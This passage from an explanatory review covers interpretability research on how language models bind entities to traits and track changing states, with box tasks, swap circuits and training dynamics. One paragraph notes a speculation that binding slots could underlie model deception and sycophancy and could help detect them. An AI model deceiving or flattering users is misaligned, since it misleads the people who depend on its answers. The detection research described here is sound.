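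Training adjusts the slots and routers together, so nobody decides in advance what each slot is for. With four slots, two took on clear roles. The current-entity slot predicts the trait of the character the text is describing, and the prior-entity slot predicts the trait of the one described just before. On new prompts, the probe was nearly perfect for the current character and did well for the previous one. It did much worse for earlier characters, except the first in the list, whose trait it could still read far into the text.

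The probe's accuracy over all characters and tokens depends on the number of slots:

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Only 32 of the 144 examples concern the current character, so a probe that read that character's trait perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 27 percent. Another 28 examples concern the previous character, and reading both traits perfectly would give about 46 percent. The results for one and two slots are close to these values. Overall accuracy is therefore low because the vectors reveal little about characters further back, not because the probe fails to read the nearest two.

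The two slots use nearly unrelated directions. Their weights correlate at 0.11, so the vector represents "the current character is calm" quite differently from "the previous character was calm". Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how similar the traits are to one another within each slot. These similarity patterns correlated at only 0.34 between the slots, which suggests that the model doesn't simply rotate the whole set of traits when it copies them. The second figure is less certain, because errors in the estimated weights also lower it.

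The slots depend on which character comes next, not on who is speaking. The same two slots appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The model didn't keep one slot for the user's characters and another for the assistant's, and it treated traits the speakers claimed for themselves like any other character's traits. Other slots also appeared in these conversations, such as one for characters the same speaker had described earlier, but they varied between model families.

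### Which questions use the copy?

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Bogdan and Lindsey tested the two slots with four kinds of question. They used shorter lists of six characters with one trait each. In the example below, the list begins "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool" and continues with Carol, David and Elaine.

To answer "Who came after Alice?", the model could look for tokens that record Alice as the previous character. An attention head that did this would be an induction head that works on whole entities instead of single words. To test this, Bogdan and Lindsey prepared a second list in which Alice and Carol swap places, so that David follows Alice. They copied the keys and values at Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the run on the original list. Those sentences contain the same words in both lists, but the copied tokens record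 Carol as the character before Bob, and Alice as the character before David.

The patch raised the score for "David" and lowered the score for "Bob". Copying the keys had more effect than copying the values, as expected if attention looks up Alice's record. Order of mention can't explain the change, since Bob and David have the same positions in both lists. However, the patch copies everything at those tokens, including any information outside the prior-entity slot. It also tests the previous character's name, whereas the probe found the slot by reading traits.

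**Do any neighbours have opposite traits?** For this question Bogdan and Lindsey changed only the estimated directions for the previous character's trait. They used lists without conflicts and edited the vector at Bob's trait, "cool", to make the character before him appear uncool:

$$\Delta^{\text{prior}}=\lambda\big[\mathbf v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool})-\mathbf v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\big].$$

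Here $\mathbf v^{\text{prior}}(x)$ is the average vector at a trait word when the previous character has trait *x*. λ was 0.1 because stronger edits seemed to destroy the record of Bob's own trait. Copying activations from a list with a real conflict would have been a poor test because the copy might include the model's conclusion that there is a conflict.

Applying the edit to the inputs of the MLPs made the model more likely to answer "yes", and the reverse edit made it less likely to. Editing the keys and values instead did not produce a conflict. The MLPs at Bob's token therefore seem to compare the two characters' traits before attention carries the result to the answer. This is the best evidence that the model uses the prior-entity directions themselves.

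**Is anyone tall?** The original list described Alice as funny, and the second list described her as tall. Copying Alice's tokens from the second list made the model more likely to answer "yes". Copying Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although the probe results imply that Bob's tokens record the previous character as tall.

**What is the tall character's name?** Here the second list swapped Alice's and Carol's traits, making Carol the tall one. Copying Alice's and Carol's tokens moved the answer towards "Carol", but copying Bob's and David's tokens had no effect.

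Asking whether anyone is tall gives the clearer negative result. After Bob's tokens are copied, they are the only ones in the list that could record a tall character, yet the model doesn't use them. In the name test, Alice's own tokens still describe her as tall, so the model might use the copy only when the original is missing. Blocking attention to Alice's tokens would test this.

Steele and colleagues found a similar preference for the original source in their texts about paintings and beliefs. How well probes can read an object's colours at a later mention depends on how far that mention is from the source. This is consistent with the language model rereading the colours when it needs them.

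### A sentence that needs two bindings at once

Most texts let a model avoid this limit, because each entity has tokens of its own. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore wrote texts that remove this option:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

Linguists call this sharing of a final phrase right node raising. "Food" is the object of both verbs in its sentence, but the model can't determine this until it processes the word. The most direct solution is to store at "food" both that Alice prepares it and that Bob consumes it.

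Storing the four words there isn't enough. Let **a** and **b** be vectors for Alice and Bob, and **p** and **c** vectors for "prepares" and "consumes". If the model simply adds them, both objects get the same sum:

$$\text{food}:\ \mathbf a+\mathbf p+\mathbf b+\mathbf c,\qquad \text{drinks}:\ \mathbf b+\mathbf p+\mathbf a+\mathbf c.$$

Storing the bindings of two entities in one token raises the binding problem again. Dai and colleagues found a grid with one direction for the entity and one for the kind of fact, but this grid wouldn't solve the problem if the model averaged two cells. "Food" belongs in the cells (1, 1) and (2, 2), and "drinks" in (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both pairs average to (1.5, 1.5), so the average wouldn't distinguish "food" from "drinks".

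Smolensky's tensor products would keep the two objects apart. "Food" would hold **a**⊗**p** + **b**⊗**c**, and "drinks" would hold **b**⊗**p** + **a**⊗**c**. The difference between them is

$$(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)\otimes(\mathbf p-\mathbf c),$$

which is zero only if the model uses the same vector for both people or for both verbs.

Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 such texts and asked four questions about each: what Alice prepares, what Alice consumes, and the same for Bob. They supplied the beginning of the answer, such as "Bob is the one who prepares", so the model had to name the object next. Guessing between the two objects gives 50 percent accuracy.

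A score of 75 percent doesn't require two bindings on one token. Suppose a model stores only that Alice prepares food and that Bob prepares drinks. It answers both questions about preparing correctly and guesses on both about consuming, so its expected score is

$$\frac{1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12}{4}=75\%.$$

Only a score clearly above this level suggests that the model has kept all four bindings.

Qwen3-32B, the model in the slot experiments, scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also gave many wrong answers. Bogdan and Lindsey list GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

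A model that reliably keeps one binding per object would probably score higher than about 50 percent. Scores near 50 percent fit better with a model that mixes the two bindings, as in the sums above. But mixing can't fully explain the results, because accuracy differed clearly between the four questions.

Two control conditions show that the models could handle the vocabulary and the questions. When each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", most models were almost perfect. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the object comes first and each person's token can store its own link to that object.

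Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the difficulty comes from having to store and retrieve two bindings at one token. Their second control supports this, but it also replaces an unusual construction with a more familiar one. The training data may have contained too few sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" for models to parse them well. The experiment measures only answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Bogdan and Lindsey had hoped to study how models encode two bindings on one token, but the open models whose activations they could examine failed the task.

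### How might the successful models do it?

Bogdan and Lindsey offer three conjectures about Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models might combine each person and verb into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares", and add both vectors to "food". Tensor products illustrate this solution. The models might instead use slots, with "Alice" and "prepares" in one and "Bob" and "consumes" in the other, so that sharing a slot shows which words belong together. Or they might avoid double storage by putting one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop after it. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' activations, so the test gives no reason to prefer any one of these conjectures.

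Both models date from November 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for later ones. Repeating the test on the newest Claude models would require a different design, because Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject requests that supply the beginning of the answer, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. A researcher could still ask Claude Opus 5 a direct question with its reasoning switched off, but users can't switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

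This matters because a model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by rewriting the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food" before answering, which gives each binding its own token. A correct answer would then show that the model understood the sentence, but it wouldn't show that one token held both bindings. For the same reason, the older models' failures are evidence only about their immediate answers.

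Bogdan and Lindsey also speculate that slots could play a part in deception and in sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Both may require a model to represent what is true alongside what the user believes. If these two representations occupied separate slots, researchers might be able to detect when a model's answer departs from its own representation of the truth, or when a user's opinion influences reasoning that the model presents as independent. Bogdan and Lindsey did not test this. The slots they found hold the traits of characters in a list, and in the conversations they used, the two speakers only described characters or themselves and never disagreed about a fact.

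## What happens when an entity's state changes?

If Carla fills a cup with coffee and nothing else happens, a model can answer a question about the cup by finding one stated pair. Suppose Carla then empties the cup and Bob pours the contents of his bottle into it. The text still pairs the cup with coffee, which is now false, and no sentence pairs the cup with its new contents, beer. The model has to find every event that affects the cup, as well as what was in the bottle.

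*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks state-tracking problems by their algebraic structure. Retrieval problems are the easiest, because nothing changes after the text states it. Problems are harder when states change but the text gives each new value outright. If Carla refills the cup with tea, for example, the latest statement about the cup gives the answer. Problems are harder still when variables interact, as when two boxes swap their contents, because each new value depends on an old one.

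### The box task

Most research on changing states uses a task from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Each text describes seven boxes that hold up to three objects each, then lists 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them between boxes. Kim and Schuster ask what each box contains after the description and again after every operation, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions per text. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right objects.

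Kim and Schuster split their results by how many operations affect the box the model is asked about. An operation changes at most two boxes, so an overall average would largely measure whether a model can repeat the opening description. Their reanalysis of an experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas illustrates the problem. In that experiment, a probe trained to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations was right about 75 percent of the time. But in 87.6 percent of the cases, the beaker ended up either empty or with its original contents. The probe's accuracy was 86.8 percent on these easy cases and 3.1 percent on the rest.

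The first models tested on the box task mostly failed it. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 tended to repeat a box's initial contents regardless of later operations. GPT-3.5 did better, giving the exact contents in more than 25 percent of cases even after seven operations on the same box. But its accuracy fell quickly towards that of a random baseline when some operations were described without naming the objects, as in "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3".

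Kim and Schuster suspected that the difference came from code in the training data, since code constantly changes the values of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this by comparing open models with versions further trained on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B were consistently better at tracking changes. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. The best model, CodeLlama 70B-instruct, reached 64.9 percent on boxes that had changed at least once.

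Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. Training on arithmetic had made FLoat-7B much better than Llama-7B at finding objects in boxes that never change, but on boxes that had changed, Kim and colleagues found that FLoat-7B scored 5.9 percent and Llama-7B 4.3 percent. A model can therefore become better at retrieving stated pairs of objects and boxes and still be almost unable to update them.

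More recent results come from Tang and colleagues, who gave two models a slightly reworded version of the task with two solved examples in the prompt:

| Operations on the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.3% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 16.1% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 6.9% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Without the examples or instructions, Llama's accuracy after one operation was only 28.8 percent. Many of CodeLlama's errors in this setting were failures to indicate that a box had become empty.

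The task format may also make models look worse than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which people carry objects from place to place. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no mistakes, even with four objects and four locations. Human readers, who had 40 seconds per story, were right 75.3 percent of the time when they wrote the answer and 79.3 percent when they chose between options. Pythia models, which don't specialise in code, reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters.

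The two tasks aren't equally demanding, though. The small Pythia models only had to give the right location a higher probability than a wrong one, and performed at or below chance when they had to write the answer. Drożdż and Heilbron also asked where an object ended up, which a model can often answer from the last sentence about that object, whereas working out what a box contains may require several sentences about different objects. The largest models in both studies date from 2024, so these scores don't show how well the newest models track changes.

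### One sequence, two hypotheses

A model could track changes by updating a stored record of every box at each operation. It could also leave the sentences as they are and gather the relevant ones when it reaches the question. Suppose a text places an apple in Box 1, a bell in Box 2 and a coat in Box 3, and then asks about Box 3 after three operations:

| Sentence | Record of Boxes 1, 2 and 3 if the model updates it | What the sentence adds if the model gathers for Box 3 |
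|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple; bell; coat | coat in |
| Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 3. | nothing; bell; coat and apple | apple in |
| Put the drum into Box 1. | drum; bell; coat and apple | – |
| Remove the coat from Box 3. | drum; bell; apple | coat out |

Both methods give the answer "apple", but the activations should differ. If the model updates a record, the activations after each operation should contain the current state of the boxes. If it gathers the relevant information only when asked, the activations after each operation should contain only what that sentence says, and the contents of Box 3 should appear only after the question mentions that box.

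Gathering doesn't require the model to keep the operations in order. For each object, the model can add 1 every time the object enters Box 3 and subtract 1 every time it leaves. The coat's total is 0 and the apple's is 1, and the model can process the sentences in any order to get these totals. This method works for any valid sequence of operations that name their objects.

The method fails on "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3" because the instruction doesn't list the objects being moved. The drum moves to Box 3 only if it was put into Box 1 before this instruction. Instructions in the standard box task do list the objects, so a model can do well without simulating the sequence.

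### Looking for a stored record

Tang and colleagues looked for such a record with probes, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained one probe for each of the task's 100 objects to predict its location (one of the seven boxes, or none) from the activations at the last token before the answer. For objects that the text mentioned, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Simpler probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box in question, were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. So when the model is about to answer, its activations contain much more information about the relevant box than about the others.

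This alone doesn't rule out an earlier record that the model no longer needs after reading the question. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the box numbers inside each operation, where a model that updates its record should store the new contents. In CodeLlama, these probes found only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the last token before the answer, these figures were 63 and 57 percent. The probes inside the operations used only the model's last layer, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers, where other studies have found much of the binding information.

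Tang and colleagues conclude that the model combines the relevant operations in parallel. If it instead applied them one after another in successive layers after the question, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Probes for the earlier contents performed worse than probes for the final contents, but both did best in about the same layers.

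### Putting objects in and taking them out

When a sentence puts a new object into a box, CodeLlama binds the object to the box much as it binds the objects in the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced a circuit for each case and found the same four groups of attention heads found earlier in Llama-7B. The heads that carry the object's position to the last token and fetch the object overlap considerably between the two circuits. The heads that connect an object with its box are mostly different, but heads from one circuit could largely replace their counterparts in the other. Both circuits also pass on the object's position in the same directions of the residual stream.

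The model still has trouble combining the two sources. After a single operation of this kind, the first object it named was right 91 percent of the time, but its whole answer was right only about 19 percent of the time. It usually listed either the original objects or the new one, rarely both. The circuits explain how it finds one correct object, but the task requires it to list them all.

Removal needs a different mechanism, because the model must avoid naming an object that the text has bound to the box. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of objects with and without a removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised those of removed objects much less, so they fell behind the others. A removed object fell behind even when the removal was from a different box, though by less.

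To find the source of this effect, Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object was present in a box, absent or removed, and then erased the directions that these probes used. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", erasing them at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again, but erasing them at "2" did not. When a sentence put an object into a box, erasing the directions was most effective at the box number, where it made the model leave out the new object but keep the old ones. They call the two signals a "remove tag" and an "exist tag".

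The tags' locations explain why removal isn't specific to one box. When the model processes "jar", it hasn't yet read which box the jar leaves, so a tag at that token can't depend on the box number. The wording of the texts may contribute to this. Sentences such as "From Box 2, remove the jar", which put the box number before "jar", would test whether the tag can become specific to a box.

In the standard task a general tag does no harm, since no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which it should cause errors, with 300 examples of each. They then erased the tag in the examples that had gone wrong. The table gives CodeLlama-13B first and Llama-3.1-70B second:

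| Text | Model wrongly leaves the object out | Erasing the tag brings it back |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

The first text describes an impossible action, so a model might reasonably be confused by it. The two pills are a fairer test, and both models often fail it. That erasing the tag usually corrects the answer is good evidence that the tag causes the error. Llama's result for the peach doesn't fit the prediction, however. The larger model almost always recognises that a later sentence has brought the peach back, so it must have some way to override the tag. (The 50 percent in that row rests on only about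 three errors.)

When an object moves, the model uses both signals, tagging the object as removed and its new box as containing it. But a general remove tag should also suppress the object at its destination, so the exist tag presumably has to outweigh it. Tang and colleagues also see signs of a weaker, box-specific form of removal. They could not find the circuit that reads the remove tag, so how the model balances the signals is still unknown.

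### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg studied a change described without naming the objects involved. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what Box R contains. A model that updates its record would bind the sock to Box R as soon as it processes the instruction. It could instead keep the original bindings and change only which one it looks up. A question about Box R would then lead to Box S's binding ID, and a question about Box S to Box R's, while a question about Box T would still lead to its own.

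Box R has ID 0 and Box S has ID 1. To answer the question about Box R, the model starts from ID 0, changes it to 1 because of the swap, and retrieves the object with ID 1, which is the sock. Oh and Demberg call this retrieval conditioned rebinding.

Activation patching in Gemma-2-9B showed how the information reached the last token. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question first. Information about the sock went directly from its place in the original description to the last token in the later layers. If the model had built a new record at the swap, information about the sock should have passed through that record.

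They also patched the full stop after the swap, where a new record might be complete. This affected the answer for the box named in the question but didn't carry over a new arrangement of all three boxes. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect, though a patch so close to the answer is weaker evidence. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra swap as a distraction.

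Path patching then identified the heads that do the work. One group picks up the box's partner from the swap sentence, and another uses it to direct the question to the partner's binding ID. Further heads carry this ID to the last token, where the final group retrieves the object. In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads chose the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of heads. The other three models gave similar results:

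| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

### What becomes of the old binding?

Since attention runs only leftward, a transformer can't overwrite an old binding at the token that holds it. It could only store a new binding at a later token and use that instead. Both studies suggest that models mostly don't do this for whole states. After a removal, the old binding remains, and the model suppresses the object when it answers. Erasing the tag brings the jar back, which wouldn't happen if the model had lost the link between the jar and its box. After a swap, the old bindings also remain, and the model uses one of them to answer a question about a different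 box.

Oh and Demberg regard their results as agreeing with those of Tang and colleagues, and they do agree on the main point, which is that models don't work out the answer until they reach the question. But Tang and colleagues then describe a parallel collection of objects and tags, while Oh and Demberg describe a chain in which each group of heads depends on the previous one. Differences between the operations can explain this. "Remove the jar" names the object, so the model can attach a tag to it, but "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" doesn't, so the model has to find the objects through their boxes.

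Neither study tested a series of swaps that affect the same box. Suppose R and S swap, and then S and T. To answer a question about Box T, the model must go back from T to S and from S to R to find the rabbit. It can't take the second step until it has the result of the first, so adding up the operations in parallel won't work.

### How many layers a chain of changes needs

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, calculated how many layers such chains require. They draw each state as a point and connect it to the earlier states it depends on. If the longest chain has *n* links, a transformer needs at least

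$$L_{\min}=\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$$

attention layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. The number grows slowly because every token works at the same time. After one layer, each state has information from one step back. In the next layer it looks at a state that has also done this, so it reaches three steps back, and after *L* layers it reaches 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 steps. Seven links therefore need three layers, and 31 need five.

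The proof assumes that a layer can connect only states that are directly linked. A model could break this rule by collecting the whole text at one token and letting an MLP sort it out. Fagnou and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a poor solution that only an oversized model would learn, and they saw no sign of it in their experiments. They trained small transformers on chains of up to 15 references between numbers and on two versions of the box task. In one version most sentences name the objects that move, while in the other every move refers only to a box's "contents":

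| Attention layers | Chains of numbers | Boxes, objects mostly named | Boxes, "contents" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | – | – |
| 2 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 65.3% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 83.7% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 84.6% | 97.0% |

The formula gives four layers for the chains of numbers and five for the boxes in the last column, and the models approach a perfect score at about those depths. Shallower models still get many answers right because the tests include shorter chains.

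Fagnou and colleagues also designed an attention layer that follows a chain of any length at once. If the matrix **A** contains the ordinary attention weights, **A**² contains the links over two steps, **A**³ those over three, and so on. The new layer uses their weighted sum, which has a simple closed form:

$$\mathbf A+\gamma\mathbf A^2+\gamma^2\mathbf A^3+\dots=\mathbf A(I-\gamma\mathbf A)^{-1}.$$

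The constant γ, usually 0.9, keeps the sum finite. One such layer solved the chains of numbers perfectly. A model combining it with one ordinary layer scored 99.1 percent on the version of the boxes task that refers to objects only as "contents", higher than a model with five ordinary layers. When most objects were named, it scored 70.6 percent, well below ordinary models with four or five layers. Fagnou and colleagues think this version of the task is too easy for the new layer to help, because the names make the contents simple to track.

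The limit can't by itself explain the errors of large models, since seven operations require only three layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. But three layers are enough only if the model combines the operations with one another before it reaches the question, and Tang and colleagues found no sign of this with their probes. A model that starts only at the question would have to follow the chain one link at a time, using about one layer for each. Writing out the intermediate states removes much of this work, because the model can then retrieve each new state as a stated pair.

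### Tracking permutations

Transformers can learn to combine operations in advance if their training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to give the order of three or five objects after each step in a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements. Rearranging five objects is a useful general test because many other tracking problems can be translated into it.

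Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, and the experiments found no evidence that any model applied them one by one. Swapping the first two objects in ABC and then the last two gives BCA, so together the swaps move the first object to the end. This is true whatever the objects are, so a model can work it out without knowing their current order. If the same two swaps follow again, the model can combine the two pairs in the next layer and get from ABC to CAB in two rounds instead of four. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, as in the calculation by Fagnou and colleagues.

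Other models first used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Four is even, so four swaps can only produce ABC, BCA or CAB, half of the six possible orders. These models then found the right one by combining rearrangements as before. The shortcut is easy to learn, but models that used it generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

Li and colleagues distinguished the two methods by patching and probing. In both kinds of model, the share of final orders that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from the doubling. A probe could read parity in early layers only in models that used the parity shortcut. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. Pythia usually learned the parity shortcut if it started from random weights, and the other method if it had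 already trained on ordinary text.

In the box task, by contrast, Tang and colleagues did not find models combining operations from layer to layer. They suggest that the explicit names explain this, because a model that can look up "apple" has little need to compute intermediate states. Training may matter just as much, since the permutation models were trained on a single task and had to report the state after every step, while CodeLlama and Llama were trained mainly to predict ordinary text and code. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either of their two methods for situations described in natural language.

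## How do models learn to bind?

Experiments on finished models can't show how binding developed. To follow its development, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch and examined it at many points during training. Its only task was to find the value of a variable in short programs such as this one:

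```
m = 2
t = m
k = 5
r = k
w = r
p = r
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w, which is 5 because w takes its value from r, r from k, and k is 5. The other three lines are distractors. Two form a separate chain that leads to 2, and the third, the line for p, branches off the chain that leads to 5.

Each program in the experiment has 16 assignments, and the variable in the question is one to four steps from its number. The program generator chooses which chain to extend with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so it is 27 times as likely to extend a given three-step chain as a given one-step chain. This produces long distractor chains. In early experiments with simpler programs, models could solve the task using shortcuts instead of general binding.

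The model has 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers with eight attention heads each. Wu and colleagues trained it to predict every next token in 450,000 programs, with 15 passes over the set, and tested it on 49,000 others.

### Three phases

The model's accuracy rose in two steep climbs, separated by a long plateau:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Method | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
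| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Choose some digit | Close to random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Prefer numbers on the first two lines | 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99% | Follow the chain | 5 |

In the second phase, the model was right more than 90 percent of the time when the answer was on the first line, and about 65 percent of the time when it was on the second. The shortcut works so often because chains that start early have more chances to grow and the program generator favours long chains, so the number at the end of a long chain is often near the top.

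Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases at similar points. Memorisation doesn't explain the final accuracy, because a model trained without 10 percent of the combinations of variables and numbers did about equally well.

### How the number reaches the answer

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to trace the number through the trained model. Their counterfactual programs changed only the number at the start of the chain.

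When the answer wasn't on the first two lines, the number moved along the chain. In the example, it would move from "5" to the "k" in "r = k", then to the "r" in "w = r", then to the "w" in the question, and finally to the colon, where the model answers. Heads in layers 6 and 7 carried out the first step, and heads in layers 7 to 9 carried out the next two. Three heads in layer 11 moved the number to the colon. One head in layer 8 took part in the second and third steps, so the model doesn't need a separate head for each step.

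The tokens on the right-hand side of the assignments also carry the name of the variable on the left. Wu and colleagues found ten directions for the number and 26 for the name. Swapping only the number directions produced the predicted answer in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 percent. The token "5" thus has the name "k" stored with it, which would let the model retrieve it by name when "k" appears later. This resembles the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described, although the experiment didn't test whether order of mention also matters.

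The model doesn't seem to keep a table of all the variables. Probes at the ends of lines identified at most 31 percent of the values assigned so far. This fits the evidence from the box task that models gather the information needed to answer a question instead of updating a full record.

The account is less complete for long chains. In four-step programs, patching traced the number only as far as the second line of the chain. The model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines, even though the traced route takes roughly one layer per step and begins only in layer 6. Perhaps the model can follow several links at once. The test may also be easier than it looks, because long chains leave little room for other numbers. If these programs still have 16 assignments, a 13-step chain that starts after the second line must start on the third or fourth,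 leaving room for at most four numbers in the program.

### Does the model abandon its shortcut?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model builds its general mechanism on top of the early shortcuts and doesn't replace them, but this is true only of the shortcut for the first line. Even at the end of training, when the answer is on that line, the model usually copies the number straight to the colon in one of the first layers. Patching the colon at that layer changes the answer in more than 80 percent of these programs. The shortcut for the second line works only early in training, and the general mechanism later takes over its cases.

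Keeping the first shortcut causes errors. When Wu and colleagues varied program length from 2 to 25 lines, the model remained accurate if the answer was on the second line or later. If the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The model therefore fails on some short programs that its general mechanism should be able to solve.

### Why binding comes late

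One explanation for the delay is that simple patterns leave little training signal for binding. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, derive this from the way attention learns. Let *s* be a head's score for the token it should attend to, *A* the resulting attention weight and *L* the model's error. Training changes *s* in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=A\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}-\sum_k A_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right).$$

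The weight *A* multiplies the whole expression, so a token that gets almost no attention also gets almost no correction. For example, if an equals sign scores 7 higher than the correct variable, the variable's weight is about e⁻⁷, or 0.001. If the lead shrinks to 1, the weight is about 0.27 and the correction is roughly 300 times as strong, other things being equal. This would make learning slow at first and then sudden.

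Zhao and Du tested the idea on small models trained on code. Binding appeared earlier when they blocked the training signal from symbols such as equals signs, and later when they added noise to the signal from variables. Their explanation may account for only part of the delay in the 16-line programs, where binding competed mainly with a shortcut based on line number.

The phases also depend on the task. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers, either of which could appear as a variable. They inserted random padding so that the model couldn't rely on fixed positions. The model first learned to add plain numbers. Its accuracy with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The last phase corrected errors on variables in places that the training data had excluded. In the finished model, the first layer stores each variable's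 name at the position of its number, and the second layer uses the name to find the number.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) also traces a temporary shortcut to the training data. In its entity-comparison task, the shortcut arose because some entities occur far more often than others. A shortcut such as "choose the first line" is therefore probably a product of the data more than a stage that every transformer must go through.

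### Training on images changes binding in text

If the data determine the shortcut, different data might remove it. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) began by observing that Qwen3-VL-8B, the version of Qwen3-8B that also processes images, did better than Qwen3-8B on a text-only retrieval task, with 76.0 percent accuracy compared with 62.6 percent.

To study binding under controlled conditions, researchers trained a small 12-layer transformer on texts with two lists. For example, the first list pairs red with a circle and green with a triangle, and the second labels the triangle item B and the circle item A. When asked which item is red, the model must answer "item A".

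The model can solve this with what Buzeta and colleagues call positional binding. It matches "red" in the question to "red" in the first list and copies that word's position, which is first. It also matches "circle" in the second list to "circle" in the first, copies the same position, and passes it to "item A". The model then answers with the item whose position matches the one from the question. It still uses the words to find the positions, but it never stores the fact that the circle is red.

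Symbolic binding, their name for the lexical mechanism, does store this fact. In one version, the model copies the colour red to the circle in the first list, then to the circle in the second list and then to item A, which it finds by colour. In the other, the model uses "red" in the question to find the circle that carries that colour, then looks for the item that belongs to a circle.

After training on text with up to eight objects, the model was perfect on lists of that length but poor on longer ones. Buzeta and colleagues then replaced the first list with pictures of coloured shapes, and later returned to text. They also tried adding filler tokens that the model couldn't attend to, in order to separate the effect of images from that of longer inputs. They ran the patching experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues on all four kinds of model:

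| Training | Main kind of binding in text | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Positional | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | Positional, with some symbolic | 57.5% |
| Images, then text | Symbolic | 69.5% |
| Images, then text with filler | Symbolic | 83.6% |

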